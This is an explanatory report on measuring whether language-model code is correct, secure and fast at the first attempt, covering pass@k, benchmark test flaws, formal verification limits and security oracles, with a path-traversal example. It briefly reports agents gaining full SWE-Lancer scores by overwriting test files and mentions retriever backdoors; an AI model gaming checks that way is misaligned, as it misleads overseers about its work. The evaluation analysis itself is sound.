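# Secure and Fast Code from Language Models at the First Attempt: The Evidence and How to Check It

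## What a claim of secure, fast code at the first attempt means

Large language models generate text, including source code, in reply to a written request. Programmers first used them to complete single functions and now use them to build whole features, often without reading the code closely, a practice called *vibe coding*. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 75% of respondents had taken it up. Developers and AI companies now say that one request to a current model yields code that works, resists attack and runs fast. These are separate claims, as a small example shows.

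### A program that works, leaks and crawls

Suppose a developer asks for a web endpoint (an address on a server to which other programs send data) that accepts a ZIP archive, unpacks it into the folder `/srv/uploads` and returns the names of the files it wrote. A model could plausibly answer with this Python:

```python
import io, os, zipfile
from flask import Flask, request, jsonify

app = Flask(__name__)
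DEST = "/srv/uploads"

@app.post("/unpack")
def unpack():
    archive = zipfile.ZipFile(io.BytesIO(request.get_data()))
    written = []
    for name in archive.namelist():
        if name.endswith("/") or name in written:
            continue
        path = os.path.join(DEST, name)
        os.makedirs(os.path.dirname(path), exist_ok=True)
        with open(path, "wb") as out:
            out.write(archive.read(name))
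        written.append(name)
    return jsonify(written)
```

Given an archive containing `notes.txt` and `img/cat.png`, the code writes both files to the folder and returns both names. Most people would accept the code after that test.

But whoever builds a ZIP archive also chooses the file names in it, and can name one `../app.py`. The code joins that name to the folder and gets `/srv/uploads/../app.py`, which the operating system resolves to `/srv/app.py`. If the server's program is stored there and the process has permission to write to it, a stranger can replace the program by uploading the archive.

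The speed problem is the test `name in written`. Python evaluates it by comparing the new name with the earlier names one after another. This takes at most 4,950 comparisons for 100 files, too few to cause a noticeable delay, but up to about five billion for 100,000 files. Also keeping the names in a Python set would cut the work to roughly one lookup per file.

The example is invented but realistic. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) includes a test task for an endpoint that extracts text from ZIP files. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) reports Python answers to an archive task that call the library's `extractall` function without a filter, which can create the same vulnerability in fewer lines.

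### Correct, secure and fast compared with what

*Functional correctness* means that the program does what the request asked for. Researchers usually check this with unit tests, which run the code on an input and compare the output with the expected one. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model, counts a program as correct if it passes a set of these tests. A program can pass and still have a bug that the tests don't cover, which is why Santos de Moura and colleagues write "functionally plausible".

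A security claim must also specify who the attacker is, what the attacker controls and which outcome counts as harm. The endpoint above is harmless if only its author ever uploads to it. Here, the attacker is a stranger who controls every byte of the upload, and the harm is a change to any file outside `/srv/uploads`. Researchers identify the flaws themselves by their numbers in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness maintained by MITRE. Escaping from the folder is CWE-22, path traversal. The endpoint also has CWE-400, uncontrolled resource consumption, because `archive.read` loads each unpacked file into memory whole, and a small but highly compressed upload can expand until the server runs out of memory.

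A verdict of "secure" means only that a program withstood the attacks that were tried. A successful exploit proves that a program is insecure, but a program that survives may still be vulnerable to an attack that nobody wrote. Vero and colleagues therefore point out that the measured share of secure programs is only an upper bound on the true share. Trying more attacks tightens that bound. Their benchmark targets 3.3 CWEs per application on average, while many earlier benchmarks targeted one.

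Performance is also relative to a baseline and a workload. The usual measure is the *speed-up*, which is the running time of a baseline program divided by that of the generated one. Suppose the baseline is a version of the endpoint that uses a set. On a two-file archive, both programs take a few milliseconds, so the speed-up is about 1. On the archive of 100,000 files, the baseline might take 20 seconds and the generated code 200, a speed-up of 0.1. A claim that generated code "is fast" therefore means little without the baseline and the input.

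Slowness can itself be a security flaw. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) runs some programs on hostile input under a time limit and treats an overrun as a denial-of-service weakness. The loop over names in the example is a nuisance when a customer uploads a large archive, but it becomes a security weakness (CWE-400) when an attacker sends 100,000 empty files to stall the server.

An *oracle* is the test or rule that decides whether code counts as correct or secure. For the endpoint, a functional oracle could compare the returned list with the expected one, and a security oracle could upload `../app.py` and then check whether any file in `/srv` has changed. A *harness* is the software around the oracle. It gives the model its task, runs the resulting code and computes the score. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, distinguishes this evaluation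 harness from an *agent harness*, the software that lets a model call tools and act on the results. Many papers call an agent harness a scaffold or an agent framework.

### Three meanings of "one-shot"

The oldest meaning of "one-shot" refers to the number of worked examples in the prompt. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that presented GPT-3, a "one-shot" prompt has one worked example, a "few-shot" prompt has several, and a "zero-shot" prompt has only an instruction. By that usage, the request for a ZIP endpoint is zero-shot, however many tries the model gets. A literature search for one-shot code generation will find both usages, sometimes with no indication of which one applies.

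In current discussions of coding, "one-shot" means one request and one submitted result, without human correction. Two quite different set-ups fit that description.

One is the *single answer*, in which the model writes its code in one response and runs nothing. Santos de Moura and colleagues gave each model a partial source file containing a function signature, a comment describing the intended behaviour, and the permitted imports, and the model filled in the function body. Many newer models reason at length before they answer, so the researchers raised the output limit for those models from 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to as many as 65,536. This is still a single answer, because the model gets no feedback from a compiler however long it reasons.

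The other set-up is a single request to a *coding agent*, a model that can use tools to read files, run code and revise its work before submitting it. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to 500 turns per task, without human involvement or network access, and graded their submissions with hidden tests. One agent had to rebuild a service that imports ZIP archives of configuration files. It wrote its own tests, noticed that the service would report success on a corrupt archive, fixed the bug and submitted the code once all 33 of its checks passed. This was a first attempt from the user's side, but the code was insecure. None of the 33 checks contained hostile input, and the code failed all four hidden security tests.

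Single-answer results and agent results are not interchangeable, because a single-answer score measures only the model, while an agent score, as Anthropic notes, measures the model and its agent harness together. The harness can make a large difference. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 57% of tasks in one agent framework and 41% in another. Santos de Moura and colleagues chose single-function tasks because an agent's extra layers would have hidden the model's own contribution.

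An agent also gets more feedback about whether its code works than about whether it is safe. It can notice a crash or a failed check and fix the fault before anyone else sees it, but a path traversal raises no error. Tools therefore probably help more with making code work than with making it safe, unless the agent thinks to attack its own program, and the size of the difference has to be measured. The tasks differ as well. The functions in CWEval average about ten lines, while the smallest type of task that Wu and colleagues set withholds an average of 155 lines from a much larger project. For any model, a good score on CWEval is therefore weak evidence about how it would do on the larger tasks.

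Neither set-up includes common practices such as pasting an error message back into the chat or generating five versions and keeping the best. The resulting code may be excellent, but it doesn't support a claim about the first attempt.

### Why only pass@1 answers the question

Models usually sample their output with some randomness, so the same request can produce working code on Monday and broken code on Tuesday. Researchers handle this with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts passes. Chen and colleagues estimate it by generating n programs for a task, with n at least as large as k, counting the c programs that pass, and computing

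pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs, picked at random from the n, all come from the n−c failures. Subtracting it from 1 leaves the chance that at least one of them passes. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

If a model writes 100 programs for one task and 30 pass, pass@1 is 0.30, because the formula reduces to c/n when k = 1. For k = 10, the fraction in the formula is 70/100 × 69/99 × … × 61/91, or about 0.023, so pass@10 is about 0.98. The reported score for the same model on the same task can therefore be 30% or about 98%, depending on k.

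Chen and colleagues show that the simpler formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, is biased. With 100 samples the difference is small: in this example, the simpler formula gives 0.972 and the unbiased formula gives 0.977. With ten samples, one of which passes, and k = 5, the simpler formula gives 0.41 and the unbiased formula gives 0.50.

A high pass@10 is useful only to someone who can tell which of the ten programs is good. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of the best of k samples when an oracle that already knows the unit tests picks it. A developer with a new request has no such oracle. Security makes the choice harder, because picking the safe endpoint out of ten requires having the attack and running it against each one, and a developer who could do that would have little need for the model to get it right unaided. A claim about the first attempt therefore depends on pass@1. Larger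 values of k measure whether the model can produce a good solution at all.

Even pass@1, when averaged over tasks, doesn't show how success varies between them. A score of 0.30 can mean that every task succeeds 30% of the time, or that 30% of tasks always succeed and the rest never do. If each task got ten attempts and needed only one success, the score would rise to about 0.97 in the first case and stay at 0.30 in the second. Anthropic also describes a stricter metric, pass^k, which is the probability that all k attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. For a team that ships many generated endpoints without review, pass^k is closer to the success rate they face.

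### Counting code that is both correct and secure

Peng and colleagues warn that a security score alone rewards code that is safe only because it does nothing. For example, no archive could harm an endpoint that ignores the upload and returns an empty list. A defence can also break the program's function. A filter that rejects every file name containing a dot blocks the malicious `../app.py`, but it also blocks the valid `notes.txt`. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) lists rejecting valid input as one way that attempts to make generated code safer go wrong.

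The functional and security oracles have to be applied to the same program. Some earlier studies measured function on one set of tasks and security on another, but a model that solves algorithm puzzles well and writes careless file-handling code could score respectably on both sets and still rarely write a file handler that works and is safe.

The *joint pass rate* is the share of all tasks whose code passes both the functional and the security tests. The *functionality-security gap* is the functional pass rate minus the joint pass rate, which is the share of all tasks whose code works but fails a security test. This code is dangerous because the user has no reason to discard it. The gap should be reported with both rates, because it can be small when a model seldom writes working code. For example, a model with a functional pass rate of 20% and a joint pass rate of 15% has a gap of only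 5 points, mostly because so little of its code works.

Percentages of secure code also depend on what one divides by. Imagine 100 tasks, 90 working programs and 25 programs that both work and withstand the attacks:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Functional pass rate | 90 / 100 | 90% |
| Joint pass rate | 25 / 100 | 25% |
| Functionality-security gap | 90% − 25% | 65 points |
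| Secure share of working code | 25 / 90 | 28% |
| Insecure share of working code | 65 / 90 | 72% |

The model's code is 25% secure as a share of all its programs and 28% secure as a share of those that work. The gap between these figures grows as the functional pass rate falls. A weaker model with 40 working programs, 16 of them secure, has a joint pass rate of 16%, but 40% of its working code is secure. It ranks above the stronger model on the second measure, even though a user is less likely to get a working, secure program from it. It may also have solved only the easier tasks. To compare models fairly on the share of working code that is secure, Zhao and colleagues include only tasks that all the models solved.

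The denominator is easy to miss in the paper's abstract, which reports that 57% of one agent's solutions are functionally correct and "only 11.8% are secure". The 11.8% is a share of all tasks, though a quick reader could take it as a share of the working solutions. Of the working solutions, 20.7% were secure.

Papers also use similar labels for different measures. Zhao and colleagues use "SecPass" for the joint pass rate, and the "sec_pass@k" of Vero and colleagues also requires that the code work. Wu and colleagues use "SecPass" for the share of tasks that pass the security tests, whether or not the code works, so the do-nothing endpoint would get a perfect score. They give the joint rate a separate name that combines "Func" and "Sec", and CWEval calls it "func-sec@k". Readers can compare SecPass figures from different papers only after checking how each paper defines the term.

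None of these rates includes speed. If 25% of tasks yield code that is correct and secure, and 50% yield code that meets some time limit, the share that yields code meeting all three requirements could be anywhere from zero to 25%, depending on how much the two groups overlap. Only a harness that applies all three tests to the same program can narrow that range.

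## Checking that code does what was asked: tests and proofs

Researchers measure correctness more often than any other requirement. The joint pass rate depends on it, because a program that only appears to work can still be counted as both correct and secure. Correctness can be checked with tests, which cover only selected inputs, or with a proof, which is a computer-checked argument that the program meets its specification on every input within a stated range. Nearly all published scores for generated code come from tests, so their reliability depends on the quality of those tests.

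### From request to verdict

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, has models resolve issues that people reported in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the check, which has four steps:

1. The model receives the specification: the text of the issue, and the project's code as it stood before the fix.
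2. The harness holds two sets of tests that the model never sees. One set fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. The other set, the regression tests, passes both before and after a good fix, and so catches damage to unrelated behaviour.
3. The harness applies the model's change to the project and runs both sets.
4. The task counts as solved only if every test passes.

A test can accept a wrong program or reject a correct one. For the ZIP endpoint, a test that checks only the returned list of names accepts a program that writes no files. A test that expects the names in alphabetical order rejects a program that returns them in archive order, even though the request didn't specify an order. The first error raises the functional pass rate and the second lowers it. If both errors are equally common, a benchmark's average can be accurate even though its verdicts on individual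 programs are wrong.

### Tests that accept wrong code

HumanEval, the set of 164 short Python problems that Chen and colleagues published with Codex, has about eight tests per problem. In 2023 Liu and colleagues released EvalPlus, which kept the problems and added many more test inputs to each. Some programs that had passed the original tests failed the new ones, so existing models scored lower.

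Larger benchmarks have the same weakness. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, cite an analysis by Yu and colleagues of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 SWE-bench problems that software engineers had screened for quality. Agents passed the tests with an incorrect patch (a proposed change to existing code) on 5.2% of its tasks, and on 7.7% of those in another subset, SWE-bench Lite. The best agents' scores often differ by less than these percentages, and correcting the errors changed 24% of the top 50 positions on the Verified leaderboard.

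Zhu and colleagues drew on such cases to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has two main criteria. A benchmark has outcome validity if a positive result means that the agent completed the task, and task validity if an agent can complete the task only when it has the ability being measured. They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found flaws in outcome validity in seven and flaws in task validity in seven.

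KernelBench, which asks for fast programs for graphics processors, used tests that incorrect programs could pass. The tests compared each generated program's output with that of a known good program on random arrays of numbers. They varied the numbers but never the shape of the arrays or their layout in memory, so a program that worked for only one shape could pass. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this overstated correctness by about 31 percentage points. Random inputs can also leave part of a function's behaviour untested. The function ReLU returns zero for a negative number and returns any other number unchanged. If a test happens to use only negative numbers, a program that always returns zero will pass, and it will probably be very fast. Weak functional tests are therefore a particular problem for speed benchmarks, because skipping part of the work is an easy way to save time.

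Agents could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of software-feature tasks, without solving any of them, because they could overwrite the test files. This is a fault in the harness rather than in any particular test.

The checklist recommends that people review each test, that benchmark developers measure how much of the code the tests exercise, and that an automatic solver show each task to be solvable. It also recommends investigating odd results, because easy tasks that agents fail may be impossible, and success on only the hard tasks may mean there is a shortcut. This advice is sensible, but tests can execute every line of code and still miss bugs. Uploading one archive that contains a folder and a picture executes every line of the ZIP endpoint, but exposes neither the path traversal nor the slow search through the list of names.

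### Tests that reject correct code

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because the original benchmark often rejected good fixes. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

OpenAI audited 138 problems (27.6% of the 500) that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them.

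That figure is a share of the 138 problems audited. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The tests for the 362 unaudited problems are probably less prone to rejecting good code, since o3 passed them regularly, but some may well be too weak. A weak test makes a problem easier to pass, and the audit chose problems that o3 repeatedly failed, so it would have left such problems out.

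In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details. One task was to make a tool in the pylint project read Python's type hints when it draws diagrams. The human fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. The issue doesn't mention that name, so the tests crash before they start if a correct solution uses a different one. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One task was based on a change to the mathematics library SymPy that resolved three separate issues with one function. The task described only one of the issues, but the tests covered all three, so models often fixed the described issue correctly and still failed. The remaining 5.1% had assorted faults.

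OpenAI says the flawed problems are extremely difficult or impossible for even the most capable model or person. If all 82 were impossible, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had seen information about the solutions in training. The company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

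OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them, which reviewers then examined in two independent ways. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and teams of five engineers per task judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates overall that about 30% of the tasks are broken. This audit did look for weak tests, which can let an incomplete fix pass. The engineers named them as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, more than twice the 4.1% found in the review with agents.

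The best models had meanwhile reached 80.3% on those tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 70 points, so at least 10 points must come from broken tasks. Some of those passes may be good solutions that happened to match what the tests required, and others may be incomplete fixes or memorized answers, but the score alone can't show which.

### Passing patches that maintainers would refuse

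Another way to check the tests is to show patches that pass them to the people who maintain the software. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years before. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

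The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches, so their judgement is noisy or their standards have shifted. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. Even after this correction, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. Their judgement put the models' scores an average of 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, compared with 35 points before the correction.

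Not all of these rejections mean that the code was wrong. Maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't fix the issue, because it broke other code, or because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The last of these reasons concerns code quality, which isn't part of a claim that code is correct, secure and fast. Rejections for failed core functionality do count against such a claim, and METR found them among patches that had passed every test. METR also warns that its comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage, because human developers usually revise their work after a review, while each agent had a single attempt. That is the right condition for testing a claim about the first attempt. The study's larger limitation is its age, since the newest model in it came out in 2025.

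The maintainers in METR's study also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue (3.7%). This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but with so small a sample, the true rate could be almost one in five. METR also checked whether failed patches were in fact good, whereas OpenAI checked whether a problem's tests could reject a good patch. These results can differ because a model can submit a bad patch to a problem with bad tests. OpenAI also chose problems that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely to be the cause. As models improve, they solve the fair problems and unfair ones make up a growing share of the rest, so over-specific tests distort the best models' scores most.

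### How a proof works

*Formal verification* uses a logical proof instead of test examples. Someone first writes a *formal specification*, which states in a precise language what must be true of the input (the precondition) and of the result (the postcondition). A tool such as Dafny, Lean, Rocq or Verus then checks a proof that the program meets the postcondition for every input that satisfies the precondition.

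This arrangement suits language models because nobody has to trust the author of the proof. A model can guess at a proof, and the checker will reject it if any step doesn't follow. But the checker compares the program only with the specification, not with what the user wanted, so a useless program can pass if the specification is bad.

Suppose a user asks for a function that sorts a list of whole numbers. Here is an attempt in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

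```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line is the postcondition. It requires that no number in the output `b` be larger than a number that comes after it, but it doesn't require `b` to contain the numbers from the input. The program ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order, so Dafny accepts the program as correct for every input. A single test on the list [2, 1, 2] would have revealed the error.

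The specification omits that the output must contain the same elements as the input, and the obvious repairs don't go far enough:

| Requirements on the output | A wrong program that meets them | Its result for [2, 1, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| Ascending order | Return an empty list | [] |
| Also the same length as the input | Return only zeros | [0, 0, 0] |
| Also no element that is absent from the input | Repeat the first element | [2, 2, 2] |
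| Also every value in the input appears at least once | Sort, drop duplicates, then fill up with the smallest value | [1, 1, 2] |
| Ascending order, and each value as often as in the input | None | [1, 2, 2] is the only possible result |

In Dafny, the last version needs one extra line, `ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)`, where a multiset records how often each value occurs. This is enough to specify sorting for whole numbers, but it wouldn't be enough for customer records sorted by surname, because two people called Smith could come out in either order, and the user may have wanted them to keep their original order.

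### Verified programs with empty or wrong specifications

Language models make such mistakes when they write the specification as well as the program. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, rebuilt an earlier research system that has a model write its solution in Dafny, and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no `ensures` clause, and so no postcondition. For those, Dafny had established that the code was well formed and would finish, but nothing general about its result. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately written specification. This figure isn't the share of meaningful proofs, because it comes from a check of the text that excludes some programs with a good postcondition written directly in the clause. The 94.7% figure is less open to this objection.

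The researchers' own system rejects programs without such a reference. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems, and 14.8% failed on another. The researchers illustrate how this can happen with a function that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only a result of zero or more, a program that returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7] passes verification.

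A specification can also cover too few inputs. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark of verifiable code generation in Lean, includes a model-written precondition that requires a number k to be smaller than the count of distinct elements in a list, although the task also allows k to equal that count. A proof under this precondition would be valid, but it wouldn't cover the case where the two are equal.

One remedy is to test the specification itself. VeriContest, a 2026 benchmark by Xie and colleagues, turns a postcondition into a small program and runs it on right and wrong answers. If the postcondition accepts a wrong answer, it is too weak. In the 2026 results on this benchmark, models rarely produced a verified program at the first attempt. For a subset of 687 problems, Vempaty and colleagues cite an end-to-end success rate of 1.88% for Claude Opus 4.7 with one attempt per problem and 5.51% for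 GPT-5.5, and report 7.79% for their own system. They caution that the set-ups differ too much for a fair ranking. By comparison, they estimate that leading models solve 60% to 90% of ordinary LeetCode-type problems when the code only has to pass tests. Models newer than Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are now available and may do better.

### Proofs for 123 existing libraries

Models have proved much more about code when a usable specification already existed and they could work at length. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

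Anthropic and Theorem started from fuzz tests, small programs that run a library on many generated inputs and check for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project maintains such tests for many libraries. Anthropic and Theorem turned each test's requirement that the program not crash into a formal statement about every input, and had Claude prove it. Rocq's kernel, the core program that checks each step of a proof, verified the results. The statements are about the compiled machine code, so the proofs also rule out crashes caused by compiler errors.

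EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs cover only inputs under 64 MB and the 239 entry points through which the fuzz tests call the libraries. In the proofs, each program runs in a single thread on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model in place of the real Linux. The work took a few weeks.

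Trying to prove that code is safe is also a good way to find bugs in it. According to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. They included logic errors and buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. One overflow was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Where Claude had to repair a library first, the proof applies to the repaired version, and older copies still have the bug. Some targets remain unproved, and Anthropic is publishing their specifications so that others can try to prove them.

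People wrote most of this code over years, and Claude produced its proofs after long work with a checker, so the project is not evidence about what a model writes at the first attempt. It does show that a user could ask for a proof along with the code, at least for properties as simple to state as the absence of crashes.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof of that kind would not rule out the path traversal in the ZIP endpoint, because the path traversal causes no crash or memory error. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules of software, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automatic tools detect. To rule out the path traversal by proof, someone would have to write down the rule that no upload may change a file outside `/srv/uploads`. Anyone who thinks of that rule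 can also write a test for it, though the test would cover only a few file names and the proof would cover them all.

Stronger specifications are possible when a written standard exists. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to the published standard for the zlib format. A typical request to a coding model is only a few sentences from the user and has no such standard to check the code against.

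A proof also applies only within its stated bounds. A proof for inputs under 64 MB does not cover a 70 MB archive. If the proof assumes a single thread, it does not cover two customers uploading at the same moment, and web servers commonly handle several requests at once.

A proof may also cover only part of a system, or a simplified copy of it. SP1 Hypercube produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly, and its developer announced in 2025 that a specialist team would verify all of its core components in Lean. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, explains that the work established strong security properties for certain parts of the system, but the system still had a bug. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude Opus 5.5 translate a software kit into Lean and obtained 16 sets of bug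 fixes from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but they point out that a proof about a translation doesn't establish that the original code is correct. Their employer sells verification services and so has an interest in saying that the remaining work is hard, but their argument is sound because the Lean version may differ from the code that customers run. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technique but finds little reassurance in the label "formally verified", since people use it for very different things.

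Finally, proving that a program finishes does not limit how long it can take, unless the specification includes a limit on the number of steps. Insertion sort, which moves each number past its larger neighbours into place, and merge sort, which repeatedly combines shorter sorted lists, both meet the complete sorting specification. But on 100,000 shuffled numbers, insertion sort makes about 2.5 billion comparisons, while merge sort makes fewer than 1.7 million.

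## Deciding whether generated code is secure

A functional test checks behaviour that somebody asked for. Few people who request a ZIP endpoint also ask that strangers be unable to overwrite the server's program, so a security oracle has to look for harm that the request never mentions. Researchers use four kinds:

| Oracle | What goes in | Code counts as insecure if | Common errors |
|---|---|---|---|
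| Static analysis | Source code and a set of rules | a rule matches | Misses flaws that no rule describes, flags harmless code |
| Model judge | Source code, sometimes with test output or a known flaw | a language model answers that it is vulnerable | Reports flaws that don't exist, passes code that never ran |
| Exploit test | A running program and a prepared attack | the attack has its intended effect | Misses every attack that nobody prepared |
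| Manual attack | The program, its source and a security expert | the expert makes an attack work | Varies with skill and time, too slow for thousands of programs |

In *SoK*, a review of research on secure code generation, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a gradual move from static analysis to exploit tests, although most benchmarks still run static checks on single functions. They prefer exploit tests because a clean scan may only mean that the scanner's rules missed a flaw, whereas a blocked attack shows that the code withstood that attack.

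### Static analysis

A static analyser reads source code without running it. Its simplest rules flag calls to risky functions. Others trace data from a *source*, where untrusted input enters the program, to a *sink*, where it can do damage, and report a problem if nothing checks the data on the way. In the ZIP endpoint, the source is the uploaded archive and the sink is the call to `open`. An analyser that traces data this way finds the path traversal only if its rules treat the file names inside an archive as untrusted.

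A bad defence is harder to spot than a missing one. Suppose the code had filtered each name with `name.replace("../", "")`. A rule that accepts this as a check would mark the code as secure. But an attacker can name a file `....//app.py`, which becomes `../app.py` once Python removes the `../` in the middle.

Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, reviewed 1,080 samples of generated code and judged 61% of them secure. The analyser Semgrep classified only 65% of the samples correctly. It still rated a similar share secure, 60%, because its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. CodeQL, another popular analyser, rated 80% secure and classified 61% correctly, the same accuracy as declaring every sample secure.

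Analysers also give conflicting results. In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) ran three analysers on the same Python programs from a small model with extra security training. CodeQL rated 99% of the programs secure, Bandit 75% and Bearer 65%. They also checked a sample of another model's programs by hand. The published counts cover 42 programs, 21 of them vulnerable. CodeQL found two of the vulnerable programs, Bandit three and Bearer nine.

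The hand-made labels can be debatable too. Dai and colleagues say, for example, that CodeQL missed a flaw in a function that runs a shell script without checking it for malicious commands. But the task was to run a backup script supplied by the caller. Whether that is a vulnerability depends on who can choose the script, which the task doesn't specify.

How much an analyser misses depends heavily on where the test programs came from. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that analysers miss about 95% of the insecure programs in the SecEvalPlus benchmark. They still miss 6% to 20% of those in RiskyPy, which was built from analysers' own warnings. Such a benchmark overstates how well analysers work, because it mostly contains flaws they can already detect.

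### Model judges

A model judge receives the code, usually with the task description, and returns a verdict. It can in principle recognise a flaw that no predefined rule covers. Its performance depends on the question it is asked.

Dai and colleagues asked two older models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3-70B, whether each of the 42 programs in their hand-checked sample was vulnerable. Qwen found 20 of the 21 vulnerable programs but also flagged 18 of the 21 safe ones. It reported that one program leaked sensitive data through its log, though the program had no logging. Llama flagged all 42 programs, so its answers did not help distinguish the vulnerable ones from the safe ones.

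Models judge more accurately when the question is narrower. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a model received a reported finding and evidence about a known vulnerability, and had to decide whether the two matched. It agreed with two security researchers on 48 of 50 findings and wrongly rejected real matches in the other two. This is good evidence for using a model to compare a finding with an answer key, but weak evidence for asking a model whether a new program is safe, because a new program has no answer key.

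Some evidence supports the broader use of model judges. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) reports that a model judge's verdicts on 100 generated Python snippets closely matched human verdicts, while Bandit's did not. The snippets came from an attack aimed at requests about file operations, so the result may not apply to other weaknesses. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that judges can match human preferences on average, but that their decisions vary with the model, task format and prompt wording.

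A model judge can still be wrong when it is given test output. DualGauge is a benchmark that runs the generated code and has a model, by default GPT-4o, score the results. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, used it on 59 Python tasks and examined many of the verdicts. In two tasks the code never ran as the tests intended, yet the judge passed every security test. Another test requested the Fibonacci number at position 10^15 to check whether the program limits its own work. The judge passed both a version that rejected the input at once and one that ran until the harness stopped it after 60 seconds.

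### Exploit tests and manual attacks

An exploit test runs the program, attacks it and checks whether the attack worked. *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the task was to write the code that reads a GIF file's dimensions in libjpeg-turbo, an image library. In several set-ups, GPT-5.4's code passed every functional test, but a GIF with a width of zero made it divide by zero. For memory errors, the usual evidence of a successful attack is a report from a *sanitizer*, which is code that the compiler adds to detect invalid memory use. For web applications, the usual evidence is that the attacker performed an action they had no right to perform.

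Because the test checks whether the attack works, a program can pass it with any effective defense. The ZIP endpoint could reject names that contain `..`, compute the final path and compare it with the permitted folder, or ignore the supplied names and generate its own. All three would stop the upload of `../app.py`, but the third would fail a functional test that expects the original names.

A program that survives an attack may still be vulnerable, because the attack may have needed a different form or never reached the code. An endpoint that deletes `../` from file names blocks `../app.py` but not `....//app.py`, which the deletion turns into `../app.py`. Yu and colleagues tested for this by writing three variants of the exploit for each of 40 tasks, for example by encoding the malicious input differently. The variants broke 7.3% of the programs that had resisted the original exploit.

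An expert attacking by hand can read the defence and design an attack around it, which a prepared exploit can't do. But at half an hour per program, attacking 30,000 programs would take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work. Researchers therefore use experts mainly to write exploits and to check a sample of automatic verdicts.

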